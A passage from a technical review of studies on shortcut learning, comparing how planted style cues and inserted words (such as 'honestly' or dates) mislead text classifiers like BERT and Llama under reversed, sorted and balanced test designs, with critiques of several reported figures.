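On their scale, a 4 for attitude means "75% similar". The formal versions of the Yelp reviews averaged 4.10 and the Shakespearean ones 4.12, so some reviews could have moved to a neighbouring star rating. Several averages over thousands of texts are exactly 4.00 or 5.00, which suggests the judge gave nearly every text the same rating, so it may have missed the bad rewrites. Zhou and colleagues don't list ratings for the casual versions. They also say they have no effective way to measure how closely a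 text matches an author's style, though they inspected samples by hand.

They concede that the label of a middling review could shift, but expect no effect on their conclusions. Whether they are right depends on whether the shift is the same for both styles. Suppose formal rewriting makes a lukewarm review sound more favourable and casual rewriting makes it sound less so. The shift would agree with the labels in the training data, where formal language goes with high ratings, but contradict them in a test set that reverses the link. A classifier that judged only the opinion expressed would then do worse on the reversed test set and appear to be following the style. Comparing the attitude scores of formal and casual rewrites of the same reviews would reveal such a shift, which is why the missing ratings matter.

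### Changing one property and keeping the rest

A rewrite that carries the cue and keeps its label can still differ from the original in other ways that a classifier could use. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They used fixed formulas to score texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescaled each score to between 0 and 1. They then gave language models 64 texts with 32 requests each, such as making a text slightly more formal and much shorter, and scored the rewrites on the same four measures.

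Chang and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the part of the movement at right angles to the request by the total movement. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 more formal but the same length, and the model makes it 0.3 more formal and 0.3 longer. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, of which 0.3 is unwanted, so the score is 0.71. The best of the Llama models they compared, with 70 billion parameters, had a median score of 0.718, so it typically moved texts about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

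Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but side effects stayed high in every model family, even when the model was told to change nothing else. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one worked but took more computation. Further training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, though some side effects remained. *DTO* (2026) likewise found that small fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-4o working from instructions alone on the related task of rewriting a story to fit one changed event.

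These results don't transfer exactly to planted cues. Most of the requests Chang and colleagues tested involved three properties at once, which is harder than making a text formal. Some of the side effects they found may also be part of what people mean by formality, since formal English tends to be harder to read. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. But the injectors in both planted-cue studies are even older models from the same Llama line, and the extra length of the formal Sydney message is the same kind of side effect.

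Changing a person's gender in a text can also introduce stereotypes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which such changes also altered people's professions. A classifier trained on such texts could appear to respond to gender while actually using job titles.

Researchers can limit the damage by checking every pair and discarding those that fail. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, takes this approach with rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt for shortening Yelp reviews requires the model to keep every fact, number, name and claim. The study accepts a rewritten pair only if it meets certain requirements, including limits on length and word overlap that vary with the type of change and the length of the text. The limits have to vary because a strict overlap rule would reject most formal rewrites like the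 Sydney message's while passing nearly every gender rewrite. A filter that favors small changes can end up selecting the texts in which the cue is weakest, so researchers need to measure recoverability again on the remaining pairs.

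## Tying the cue to the label in training and test sets

Once the rewrites have passed their checks, a researcher has at least two versions of every text, such as a formal and an informal one. The researcher chooses which version of each text to include, and these choices determine how strongly the cue correlates with the label. Making the correlation different in the training and test sets lets the researcher measure how much a classifier relies on the cue.

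### The fully reversed design

Wan and colleagues describe the link between a cue *e* and a label *y* with a joint distribution, P(e, y), which gives the share of texts that have each combination of the two. For example, *e* can be a formal or informal tone, and *y* can be true or false. Ten of their 16 datasets have 1,000 texts each, half of them true, and they split each dataset into 600 texts for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They can use the formal version of every true text and the informal version of every false one in the training set, then do the opposite in the test set. If half the texts in each set are true, the counts are as follows.

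| | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version | 300 in training, 0 in test | 0 in training, 100 in test |
| Informal version | 0 in training, 100 in test | 300 in training, 0 in test |

In the training set, half the texts are formal and true, and the other half are informal and false. The 200 test texts reverse this pairing, so the formal texts are false and the informal ones are true. Both sets are still half formal and half true, so a classifier can't do badly on the test set merely because formal texts or false texts have become more common. The test texts are also rewrites of the same sources that the researchers use to score a classifier on original texts, so the comparison covers the same claims.

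The validation set ties the cue to the label in the same way as the training set. Researchers use it to choose among versions of a classifier saved during training, so they will tend to choose one that uses the cue. When Wan and colleagues trained DeBERTa on the AntiVax tweets, its accuracy on the reversed test set fell as training went on, so an early version would have looked more robust.

### Running the experiment both ways

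Formal language can be paired with true texts in training and false ones in testing, or the reverse. Wan and colleagues run both assignments and average the accuracies, because one may be easier than the other for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Suppose the injector keeps the telltale details of false texts when it writes formally but loses some of them when it writes informally. A test set with formal false texts would then be easier than one with informal false texts, whatever the classifier had learned about tone. If a classifier that ignores tone scored 80% on the easier assignment and 70% on the harder one, the average of 75% would be a fair estimate of its ordinary accuracy. A researcher who had run only the harder assignment might mistake the 70% for the effect of a shortcut.

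The three generic prompts give six settings instead of two, presumably one for each way of using one prompt for the true texts and a different one for the false texts.

In the only assignment Zhou and colleagues describe for their restyled reviews, formal language goes with high ratings. This is the opposite of the beer-review example they use to introduce the problem. If formal rewriting makes a lukewarm review sound more favourable, nothing in their design cancels that effect.

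### What an accuracy of 7% means

A wrong answer on an ordinary test set gives no hint of its cause. In the fully reversed design with two labels, every test text has a cue that went with the wrong label in training. A classifier's prediction is therefore either the correct label or the label that the cue went with, and

cue-following rate = 1 − accuracy

When Wan and colleagues planted simple or complex word choice, BERT's accuracy averaged 7.0% over the 16 datasets, so its cue-following rate was 93%.

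The word choice may not have caused all of those predictions, because a classifier that ignores word choice still makes mistakes, and on this test set every mistake counts as following the cue. BERT was wrong on roughly a quarter of the rewrites even when the researchers planted no correlation, so the 93% should be compared with about 25%, not zero. Under the gender cue, BERT scored 74.3%, so 25.7% of its predictions counted as following the cue, which ordinary mistakes alone could explain.

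Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. If rewriting had garbled the texts or made many labels wrong at random, accuracy would fall towards 50% but not below it. A classifier that scores 7% must have learned something very reliable, because swapping all its answers would make 93% of them right. Wrong labels could produce such a score only if rewriting had turned nearly every true text false and nearly every false text true, and the human checks rule that out. Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs, so the typical run probably followed the cue slightly more often.

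They give the fall in accuracy as a share of the original figure. BERT's fall from 78.1% to 7.0% is 71.1 percentage points, or 91.0% in relative terms. The relative figure has a useful interpretation under a simple assumption. Suppose a classifier follows the cue on a share *f* of the texts and judges the rest with its ordinary accuracy *a*. Following the cue is always wrong on this test set, so

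accuracy = (1 − f) × a, and therefore f = 1 − accuracy / a

which is the relative drop. With an ordinary accuracy of 75% on rewritten texts, *f* comes to about 91%. Real classifiers probably weigh the cue and the other evidence together and don't switch between them, so this is only a rough guide.

A relative drop in accuracy can also mislead. If a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50%, the relative drop would be 36%, which looks like substantial reliance on a cue, but a classifier that had learned nothing would also score 50%. It helps to look at the accuracy before the relative drop.

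### Two ways to weaken the link

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlating the cue with the label in training, then fully reversing the correlation in the test set, is an extreme case. For their AntiVax experiment, they made the reversal less extreme with a parameter, α, the share of training and validation texts that follow the test set's pattern. The fully reversed design has an α of 0. With 600 training texts and α at 10%, 60 texts pair tone with label as the test set does, which helps a classifier at test time, while the other 540 have the opposite pairing, which misleads it.

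When α is 50%, formal texts in the training set are true as often as false, so tone is uninformative and a classifier should reach its ordinary accuracy. Raising α from 0 to 50% weakens the cue, and raising it from 50% to 100% strengthens the cue in a direction that helps the classifier. A higher α therefore doesn't mean more harm, although Wan and colleagues' name for it, the ratio of shortcuts to authenticity associations, can suggest that it does. A classifier that ignores tone would have the same accuracy at every α, so a steeper accuracy curve means the classifier relies more on the cue.

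Zhou and colleagues use a graded link instead, because Yelp reviews have five ratings. Each rating has its own base probability that a review appears in its formal version rather than its casual one. They multiply these probabilities by λ in the training set and reverse their order in the reversed test set.

| Rating | Training, λ = 1.0 | Training, λ = 0.6 | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0% | 0% | 100% |
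| 2 stars | 25% | 15% | 75% |
| 3 stars | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 stars | 75% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 stars | 100% | 60% | 0% |

They describe λ as the strength of the shortcut, but lowering it makes only the casual tone less informative about the rating. The training set has equally many reviews of each rating. If each rating has 100 reviews, 100 of the 250 formal reviews (40%) have five stars at λ = 1.0, and 60 of 150 (also 40%) do at λ = 0.6. A formal tone is therefore as good a sign of a high rating as before, but it is rarer, since 30% of the reviews are now formal instead of 50%. None of the casual reviews has five stars at λ = 1.0, while about 11% do at λ = 0.6. By contrast, α leaves the numbers of formal and informal texts unchanged and weakens both signals equally.

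### Why the two sets of drops don't compare

Restyled reviews lowered BERT's accuracy by 19.3 points when λ was 1.0, but by only 4.1 points when λ was 0.6. Comparing the 19.3-point loss with the 71.1 points that BERT lost in Wan and colleagues' experiment does not show that their cue was nearly four times as harmful.

The designs differ mainly in how much learning the cue helps a classifier. In the fully reversed design, tone alone predicts every training label. With Zhou and colleagues' strongest setting, a classifier that predicts five stars for every formal review and one star for every casual one gets 40% of the training set right, compared with 20% for guessing, so it still needs the review's content to do well. Three-star reviews are half formal in both the training set and the reversed test set, so relying on tone can't lower accuracy on them much. With five ratings, a classifier can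 also make errors that don't come from following the cue. For example, giving four stars to a casual five-star review is an ordinary mistake, because casual language went with low ratings in training.

The two groups also measure the drop in accuracy from different starting points. Wan and colleagues start from accuracy on the original texts, which have no planted cue. Zhou and colleagues start from a test set in which the cue follows the training pattern and helps the classifier, so their drop includes both the loss of that help and the harm the cue does when the pattern changes. Measured from Zhou and colleagues' starting point, BERT's drop in the fully reversed design might have started from close to 100% instead of 78.1%. Wan and colleagues also freeze the encoder, while Zhou and colleagues fine-tune all of it, so even identical drops would come from different kinds of classifier.

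### Splits made by sorting existing texts

A researcher can also reverse the pairing of cue and label without rewriting texts, by sorting those that already have the cue. Wan and colleagues did this with the four cues they suspected in natural articles: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and predictability of wording. They put texts with one pairing of cue and label in the training set and texts with the opposite pairing in the test set. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on a random set of equal size.

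Sorting wastes texts because each one can be used only in the set that its cue and label fit, and texts with neutral sentiment fit neither set. The resulting test sets contain 2 to 92 texts. The table converts some of DeBERTa's percentages back into numbers of correct answers.

| Dataset and cue | Test texts | Correct after random training | Correct after sorted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, style | 2 | 1 | 2 |
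| Twitter16, sentiment | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Pheme, sentiment | 29 | 26 | 9 |
| Kaggle2, topic | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| NQ-Misinfo, style | 92 | 43 | 0 |
| Streaming-Misinfo, style | 92 | 90 | 13 |

Wan and colleagues report the COCO result as a 100% increase, but the increase is only one correct answer. The classifier lost more correct answers on Streaming-Misinfo than on NQ-Misinfo (77 against 43), although the relative drop was smaller (86% against 100%). Wan and colleagues concede that some results may be due to randomness.

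The 90 correct answers on Streaming-Misinfo are also suspicious because the detectors otherwise do little better than guessing on its short factual claims. A classifier that weak could get 90 out of 92 right if nearly all the test texts had the same label and it favoured that label. Wan and colleagues list only the total sizes of the sorted sets, so it isn't clear how many texts in each were true. If more of the sorted training texts had the opposite label, some of the fall to 13 would be due to that imbalance and not the style.

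Sorted texts have the advantage that people wrote them, but the correlation is as artificial as a planted one. Wan and colleagues found that the four properties were distributed similarly in true and false texts in most datasets, so the strong correlation in the training sets comes from how the texts were selected. Their results show what a classifier would do if a dataset had such a correlation. Sorting also introduces other differences between texts, which planting avoids, because negative and positive news stories cover different events.

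### The same test on larger sets

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, applied sorted splits to social bot detection, which means deciding from an account's posts whether a program or a person runs it. They sorted accounts by the sentiment, emotion, topic and human values in their tweets. They kept equal numbers of bots and humans, which avoids label imbalance, and their test sets were much larger. The sentiment split of Twibot-20, a dataset of Twitter accounts, had 4,004 accounts for training and 1,002 in the reversed test set.

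Their classifier was a frozen RoBERTa with a small trained network on top. It got 68.2% of the reversed test set right after random training, but only 5.1% after training on a set in which bots were positive and humans negative (or the opposite). Its cue-following rate therefore rose from 31.8% to 94.9%. Freezing the encoder evidently doesn't stop a classifier from using a cue that the encoder already captures.

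Zheng and colleagues also scored both classifiers on a balanced test set, in which sentiment had no link to the label. The randomly trained one got 68.5%, almost the same as on the reversed set, so the reversed accounts weren't inherently harder. The one with sorted training got 52.3%. If half of the balanced set follows the training pattern and half reverses it, and this classifier scores 5.1% on the reversed half, it must score about 99.5% on the other half, and would score about as high on any test set that matched its training data.

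The same classifier was less affected by the cue on older and easier datasets. On Cresci-2015, sorting by topic reduced its accuracy on the reversed set only from 98.5% to 94.1%, and sorting by sentiment reduced it from 94.5% to 56.5%. This is probably because bots in that dataset are easy to recognise from other evidence in their tweets, so the cue adds less information. If so, misinformation detectors would be more vulnerable, since they often have little other evidence to use, but the datasets differ in many ways besides difficulty.

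On Twibot-20, a classifier that also used the network of connections between accounts still fell from 71.0% to 6.0% under the sentiment split.

The abstract of *Bot Meets Shortcut* reports an average relative drop of 32%, which seems mild compared with these figures. That average appears to combine results from the reversed and balanced test sets. On the reversed sets alone, the RoBERTa classifier's average relative drop was 50%.

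### Balancing the cue instead

Researchers can also use the procedure for planting a shortcut to remove one. If they use each version of the cue in half of the true texts and half of the false ones, all four combinations of cue and label are equally common. The cue then doesn't help predict the label, so training doesn't push a classifier to rely on it.

Zheng and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model rewrite tweets in their sorted training sets, changing the cue with as few altered words as possible. For each label, they kept the original tweets of a random half of the accounts and used rewritten tweets for the other half. Rewriting equal shares of bots and humans also keeps the model's style from becoming a cue. The table gives accuracy on the reversed Twibot-20 test sets.

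| Cue | Sorted training | Sorted training, half rewritten | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5.1% | 28.8% | 68.2% |
| Emotion | 11.0% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Topic | 16.4% | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| Values | 18.0% | 40.7% | 69.1% |

For topic, balancing restored almost all of the lost accuracy. For sentiment, it raised accuracy from 5.1% to 28.8%, which Zheng and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 466%, but the classifier still followed the cue on 71% of the accounts. Their most elaborate method, which also fine-tuned the encoder on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets, raised sentiment accuracy to 41.5%, a reported gain of 715%. These relative gains are large because the starting accuracy was so low, and even 41.5% is worse than guessing.

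One reason for the partial success is that the language model couldn't always change the cue as requested, so some accounts got a mixture of original and rewritten tweets. Changing few words may also leave traces of the old sentiment. The prompt creates a further risk because it includes the user's label, bot or human, and an instruction to preserve the corresponding features. A model might make the bots' tweets more stereotypically bot-like, which would add a new cue to the training set.

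The rewriting also changes what the tweets say. In one example, a user who was "having a hard time" with a programming topic is having a great time in the rewritten tweet. This is acceptable in bot detection because the label describes the account, but the same edit could make a true news report false.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, balanced correlations that they found in real reviews. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind the restyled Yelp reviews.) Their cues are subjects that a review mentions. Film reviews on IMDB that discuss the music, for example, are mostly favourable. The researchers measured reliance on such a cue with

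bias = (accuracy with the subject − accuracy without it, on positive reviews) − (the same difference on negative reviews)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of positive reviews that mention music and 90% of those that don't, but 83% of negative reviews that mention music and 90% of those that don't. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points, even though overall accuracy barely depends on whether a review mentions music. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, had a bias of 12.07 points for music when fine-tuned in full.

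ChatGPT balanced each subject by adding mentions of it to reviews with the label that was rarer for that subject. For example, it added a sentence about a zoo's small café with limited choices to a complaint about the zoo, which gave the training set another negative review that mentions food. Over eight subjects, the average size of the bias fell from 4.90 points to 2.74. Discarding surplus reviews until the labels were even reduced it only to 3.43, and accuracy fell in about half the cases because the classifier had less training data. Hiding the ten words most closely associated with each subject reduced the average only to 4.41, evidently because the classifier could still recognise the subject without them.

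The bias for music fell to 4.05 points, but the bias for style in shoe reviews fell only from 11.56 to 9.16, and the bias for colour rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues chose these eight subjects because the original classifier's bias exceeded 1 point on each, so some of the measured fall could be due to chance. The added sentence about the café is a mild complaint, so besides balancing the cue, it gives the classifier a little more evidence for the correct label.

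## Style cues and inserted words in fine-tuned classifiers

When Wan and colleagues planted the gender cue, BERT did about as well on the reversed test set as it did on rewrites with no planted correlation. But the age and gender prompts left so little trace in the texts that this doesn't show how a classifier would treat a subtle cue that is actually present. The restyled texts of Zhou and colleagues allow a better test, because a review in mock-Shakespearean English is easy to recognize. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT and also inserted cue words into the same two datasets with the same probabilities, so we can check whether a cue does less harm when it runs through a whole text than when it is a single word.

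### BERT on restyled texts

Zhou and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from macro F1, a score that counts every label equally, however rare it is. It starts from two numbers for each label. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts with that label that the classifier finds. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

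and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. Suppose 80 of 100 comments are neutral and the rest express one of three emotions. A classifier that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for neutral and zero for each emotion, so its macro F1 is only 0.22.

The table gives BERT's macro F1, averaged over five runs, at the strongest link between cue and label (λ = 1.0). The matching test set pairs cue and label as the training set does. The synonyms are 15 phrases such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking", and the place cue is an opening sentence that names a country or city.

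| Cue | Yelp, matching | Yelp, reversed | Yelp, drop | Go Emotions, matching | Go Emotions, reversed | Go Emotions, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.834 | 0.353 | 0.481 |
| Synonyms | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.203 | 0.826 | 0.489 | 0.337 |
| Country or city | 0.652 | 0.318 | 0.334 | 0.845 | 0.418 | 0.427 |
| Formal or casual | 0.612 | 0.397 | 0.215 | 0.805 | 0.313 | 0.491 |
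| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.605 | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.642 | 0.192 | 0.451 |

Style cues reduced performance about as much as inserted words did. On Go Emotions, formal and casual language lowered BERT's performance by 0.491, and the word "honestly" lowered it by 0.481. On Yelp, imitations of famous authors had a slightly larger effect than "honestly", and formal or casual language had an effect about a third smaller. The inserted set of synonyms had the smallest effect in both datasets.

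The cues rank somewhat differently by accuracy on Go Emotions. "Honestly" lowered BERT's accuracy by 71.2 points, but the stylistic cues were also harmful, with formal or casual language lowering it by 58.8 points and author style by 55.0. The neutral comments probably explain the different ranking, since none of them contains "honestly" in the training set and all of them do in the reversed test set. BERT still got 88.8% of unmodified comments right, which makes sense if most comments are neutral, because the absence of the word is then still a good sign of the correct label.

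The effect of the style cues also lasted longer as Zhou and colleagues weakened the cues' link with the label. The next table gives the drops in macro F1 at the two lower settings of λ.

| Cue | Yelp, λ = 0.8 | Yelp, λ = 0.6 | Go Emotions, λ = 0.8 | Go Emotions, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.081 | 0.023 | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Synonyms | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.096 | 0.041 |
| Country or city | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.065 |
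| Formal or casual | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.204 | 0.116 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.313 | 0.162 |

Author style has the largest drop in every column, but part of that may be because rewriting damaged the texts. Even on the matching test set, where the cue helps, BERT scored only 0.642 on the Shakespeare and Hemingway versions of Go Emotions, compared with more than 0.8 with every other cue. An amused remark probably sounds less amused in Shakespeare's English, and a classifier with less evidence about the emotion is more likely to rely on the style.

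The comparison is cleaner for formal and casual language on Go Emotions, where BERT's matching score is close to its score with "honestly" and the two training sets are the same size, unlike those for Yelp. At λ = 0.6, the drop is still 0.116 for formal or casual language but only 0.048 for the single word.

For the inserted words, Zhou and colleagues also checked what BERT's predictions depended on by running SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of a text, on 100 Yelp reviews. On average, "honestly" raised the five-star score by 1.58 and lowered the one-star score by 0.85, while the other words averaged close to zero. They report no such analysis for style, where the results would be harder to interpret because no single word makes a review formal.

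### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, models from 2023 and 2024 with roughly 60 to 120 times as many weights as BERT. They didn't fine-tune these in full. They used a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight tables. Where the original model computes with a table *W*, the tuned one computes with

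W + BA

in which *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 weights. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, and together they hold 1,536 numbers. At rank 64 they hold 98,304. Because the corrections act inside the model, LoRA can change the vectors it computes, which training on top of a frozen encoder can't do. The variant here, QLoRA, also stores the fixed weights at lower precision to save memory.

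The table compares the drops in macro F1 on Go Emotions, again at λ = 1.0.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| Synonyms | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
| Country or city | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Formal or casual | 0.491 | 0.359 | 0.367 | 0.315 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

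The place names had almost no effect on any of the three Llama models, and the synonyms had almost no effect on two of them. But all three lost more than 0.3 with each of the two style cues. So the larger models were affected much less than BERT by some insertions, but only a little less by style.

The differences among the Llama models on "honestly" are probably not very informative. Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell by an average of 20.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 25 points between runs, so the model must have learned to rely on the word in some runs but not in others.

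The macro F1 figures for the Llama models on Yelp look unreliable. Llama 3 8B scored 0.395 on the reversed test set for formal or casual language, although its accuracy was 61.0%. The set has the same number of reviews for each rating, so the two scores should be fairly close. One possible cause is that Llama writes its rating out as text. If it occasionally wrote something other than 1 to 5, the scoring program may have counted that answer as an extra label with an F1 of zero, which would lower the average. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Yelp fell by 1 to 10 points, depending on the cue, and Llama 2 13B's fell by 8 to 11, with one exception.

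The exception is "honestly", which apparently lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 72.7% to 16.9%. That would be by far the largest drop for any Llama model on Yelp, but it seems to come from a single run, and the figures are inconsistent. About half the reviews in the matching test set contain no "honestly", so they are identical in the unmodified set. If the model got 72.7% of the matching set right, then at least 22.7% of all the reviews must be both unchanged and correctly rated, but the reported accuracy on the unmodified set is only 17.6%. Something probably went wrong in the run or the scoring, so it is safer to leave this result out.

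Style hurt the Llama models much more on Go Emotions than on Yelp. One possible reason is that Go Emotions has only 1,619 training texts, while the restyled Yelp set has 4,500. Another is that Yelp reviewers tend to indicate several times whether they were happy, while a short comment may contain only one hint of the writer's emotion. Either difference could be enough to explain the gap, and Zhou and colleagues didn't vary them separately.

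### One inserted date

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) tested how small an insertion can be and still create a shortcut under LoRA. They used two Snowflake embedding models, with 22 and 335 million parameters, which turn a text into a vector as BERT does. Their other models, including Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, generate text, so they are not encoder classifiers like those in the rest of this comparison.

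In the simplest experiment, every training text of one class had a date, such as "2014-09-25", inserted at a random position, and the texts of the other class had none inserted. All 25,000 test texts then had a date inserted. Without any inserted dates, the model assigned 14,003 test texts to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. It assigned 24,686 (98.7%) to class 0 after training with dates in class 0, and 24,488 (98.0%) to class 1 after training with dates in class 1.

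Sekhsaria and colleagues also report what they call accuracy degradation, which is the accuracy on test texts that carry the cue as in training minus the accuracy on clean texts. This figure is easy to misread because it measures how much the cue helps when it is right, so it can't be compared with a drop in accuracy on a reversed test set. When half the texts of one class carried a date, the gap was about 4 points for the 335-million-parameter model, whether the date was at the beginning, the end or a random position.

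They found that the effect of the LoRA rank depended on how much text was inserted. With a single country name or HTML tag per text, the gap grew from 0.7 points at rank 1 to about 3 at rank 64. Single dates didn't follow this trend in the larger embedding model. When dates made up a tenth of each affected text, the gap shrank from 11.5 points to 4.0. They conclude that a higher rank makes a model more robust against heavy insertions.

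Sekhsaria and colleagues' own figures for longer training weaken that conclusion. With heavy insertion of dates, the smaller embedding model had a gap of 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64 after 500 training steps. After 30,000 steps, the gap was 5.3 at rank 1 and 4.3 at rank 64. Longer training removed most of the difference between the ranks, though not the effect itself, as they stress. The rank-1 model may simply have needed more time to learn the task.

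### Training methods designed to prevent shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues tried three methods from 2021 and 2023 that might avoid the shortcuts ordinary training can produce. A2R and CR (causal rationalization) first select the parts of a text that seem to justify the label, then predict from those parts. AFR fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, uses its predictions to find the kinds of examples that are rare in the training data, and retrains the last layer with extra weight on those examples. The table shows the drops in macro F1 on Yelp.

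| Cue | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.310 | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.309 |
| Synonyms | 0.203 | 0.049 | 0.153 | 0.219 |
| Country or city | 0.334 | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.289 |
| Formal or casual | 0.215 | 0.320 | 0.103 | 0.200 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.334 | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.316 |

A2R almost eliminated the effect of the place names. Zhou and colleagues point out that it selects whole sentences, so it can leave out the one that says where the customer wrote the review. That doesn't work for style, since any sentence it selects from a formal review will also be formal. A2R did worse than ordinary BERT on both style cues.

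CR has the smallest drops from style cues, largely because its scores start lower. On the reversed test set for formal or casual language, its macro F1 was 0.413, hardly above BERT's 0.397. For author style, it was 0.280 against BERT's 0.271. CR did help somewhat, since its accuracy on the two reversed sets was 6 or 7 points higher than BERT's, but on the matching sets it was 7 to 11 points lower.

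AFR changed very little. At λ = 1.0, the training data contains no formal one-star reviews and no casual five-star reviews, so AFR had no counterexamples to weight more heavily at either end of the scale.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report better results with invariant risk minimization, a method that needs at least two sets of training texts in which the cue has different strengths. In one experiment they inserted a word that agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one set and 90% in the other. In the test set it always disagreed. Ordinary training pools the two sets. Invariant risk minimization keeps them apart and looks for a classifier *f* that makes the following sum small:

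Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + β · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the average loss on set *e*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The slope shows whether multiplying all the classifier's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss on that set. It is zero when the classifier is neither overconfident nor underconfident on the set overall.

A classifier that relies on the inserted word can't satisfy this condition in both sets. The best score is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in the first set, where the word is right 70% of the time, and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. Any single score makes the classifier overconfident in the first set or underconfident in the second, which increases the penalty. Evidence that is equally reliable in both sets doesn't add to the penalty, so training shifts towards it.

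Grunenwald and colleagues tested three datasets, each with three ways of creating the correlation. Their method beat ordinary training on the reversed test sets in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on data that followed the training pattern, because the cue would have helped there. All these results come from a frozen DistilBERT with a single layer on top, and none of the nine cases used a rewritten style as the cue. The argument about confidence should also hold for a formal tone, as long as a researcher has two sources of text in which tone and label are linked to different degrees.

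### A newer experiment with style

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, planted style cues with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a stronger model than Llama 2. They had it rewrite sentences from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative remarks about films, in either Generation Z slang or Shakespearean English. For example, a film that "delivers a surprising punch" became "lowkey intense" in slang and "doth deliver a blow most unexpected" in Shakespearean English. In the training set, they paired slang with positive remarks and Shakespearean English with negative ones, in proportions from 50/50 (no link) to 90/10. They assigned styles at random in the test set.

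Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and style. A classifier that relies on style does well on positive slang and negative Shakespeare and badly on the other two. At 90/10, one training example in ten had the opposite pairing, but BERT's worst-group accuracy was still only about 0.27.

The experiment also compares two ways of classifying. BERT is a discriminative classifier, which estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. Kasa and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, on texts with the label in front. To classify a new text, they computed how probable the text is after each label and chose the label with the higher result:

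ŷ = argmax_y log P(x | y), where log P(x | y) = Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, y)

This method sums over every token in the text, so it is sensitive to style. If Shakespearean English usually follows the negative label in training, words such as "doth" and "'tis" become a little more probable after that label. In a favourable remark, they can together outweigh the one or two words that express approval. GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to zero at 90/10 and below BERT's at every strength of the link between style and label.

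BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design, size and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues don't treat this comparison as proof that the generative method caused the difference in results. Their main evidence comes from experiments on artificial numerical data, in which the two kinds of classifier were nearly the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and were trained the same way. The generative classifier again relied more on the misleading feature.

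The reported overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both models can't be right if labels and styles are evenly distributed in the test set. Each combination would then make up a quarter of the set, and a model with 0.27 accuracy in one quarter could reach at most (3 + 0.27)/4, or 0.82, overall. GPT-2 could reach only about 0.75. The 0.90 may come from a test set with the same pattern of labels and styles as the training data. The paper lists only one random seed for the language models, so the exact worst-group values could change in a second run.

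### Why some cues become shortcuts

Knowing whether a cue is a style or a word, or whether it is subtle or obvious, doesn't predict these results very well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, propose two more useful terms, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A model may prefer a less predictive feature if it is available enough.

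Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar view of language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how extractable it is after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides. Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal.

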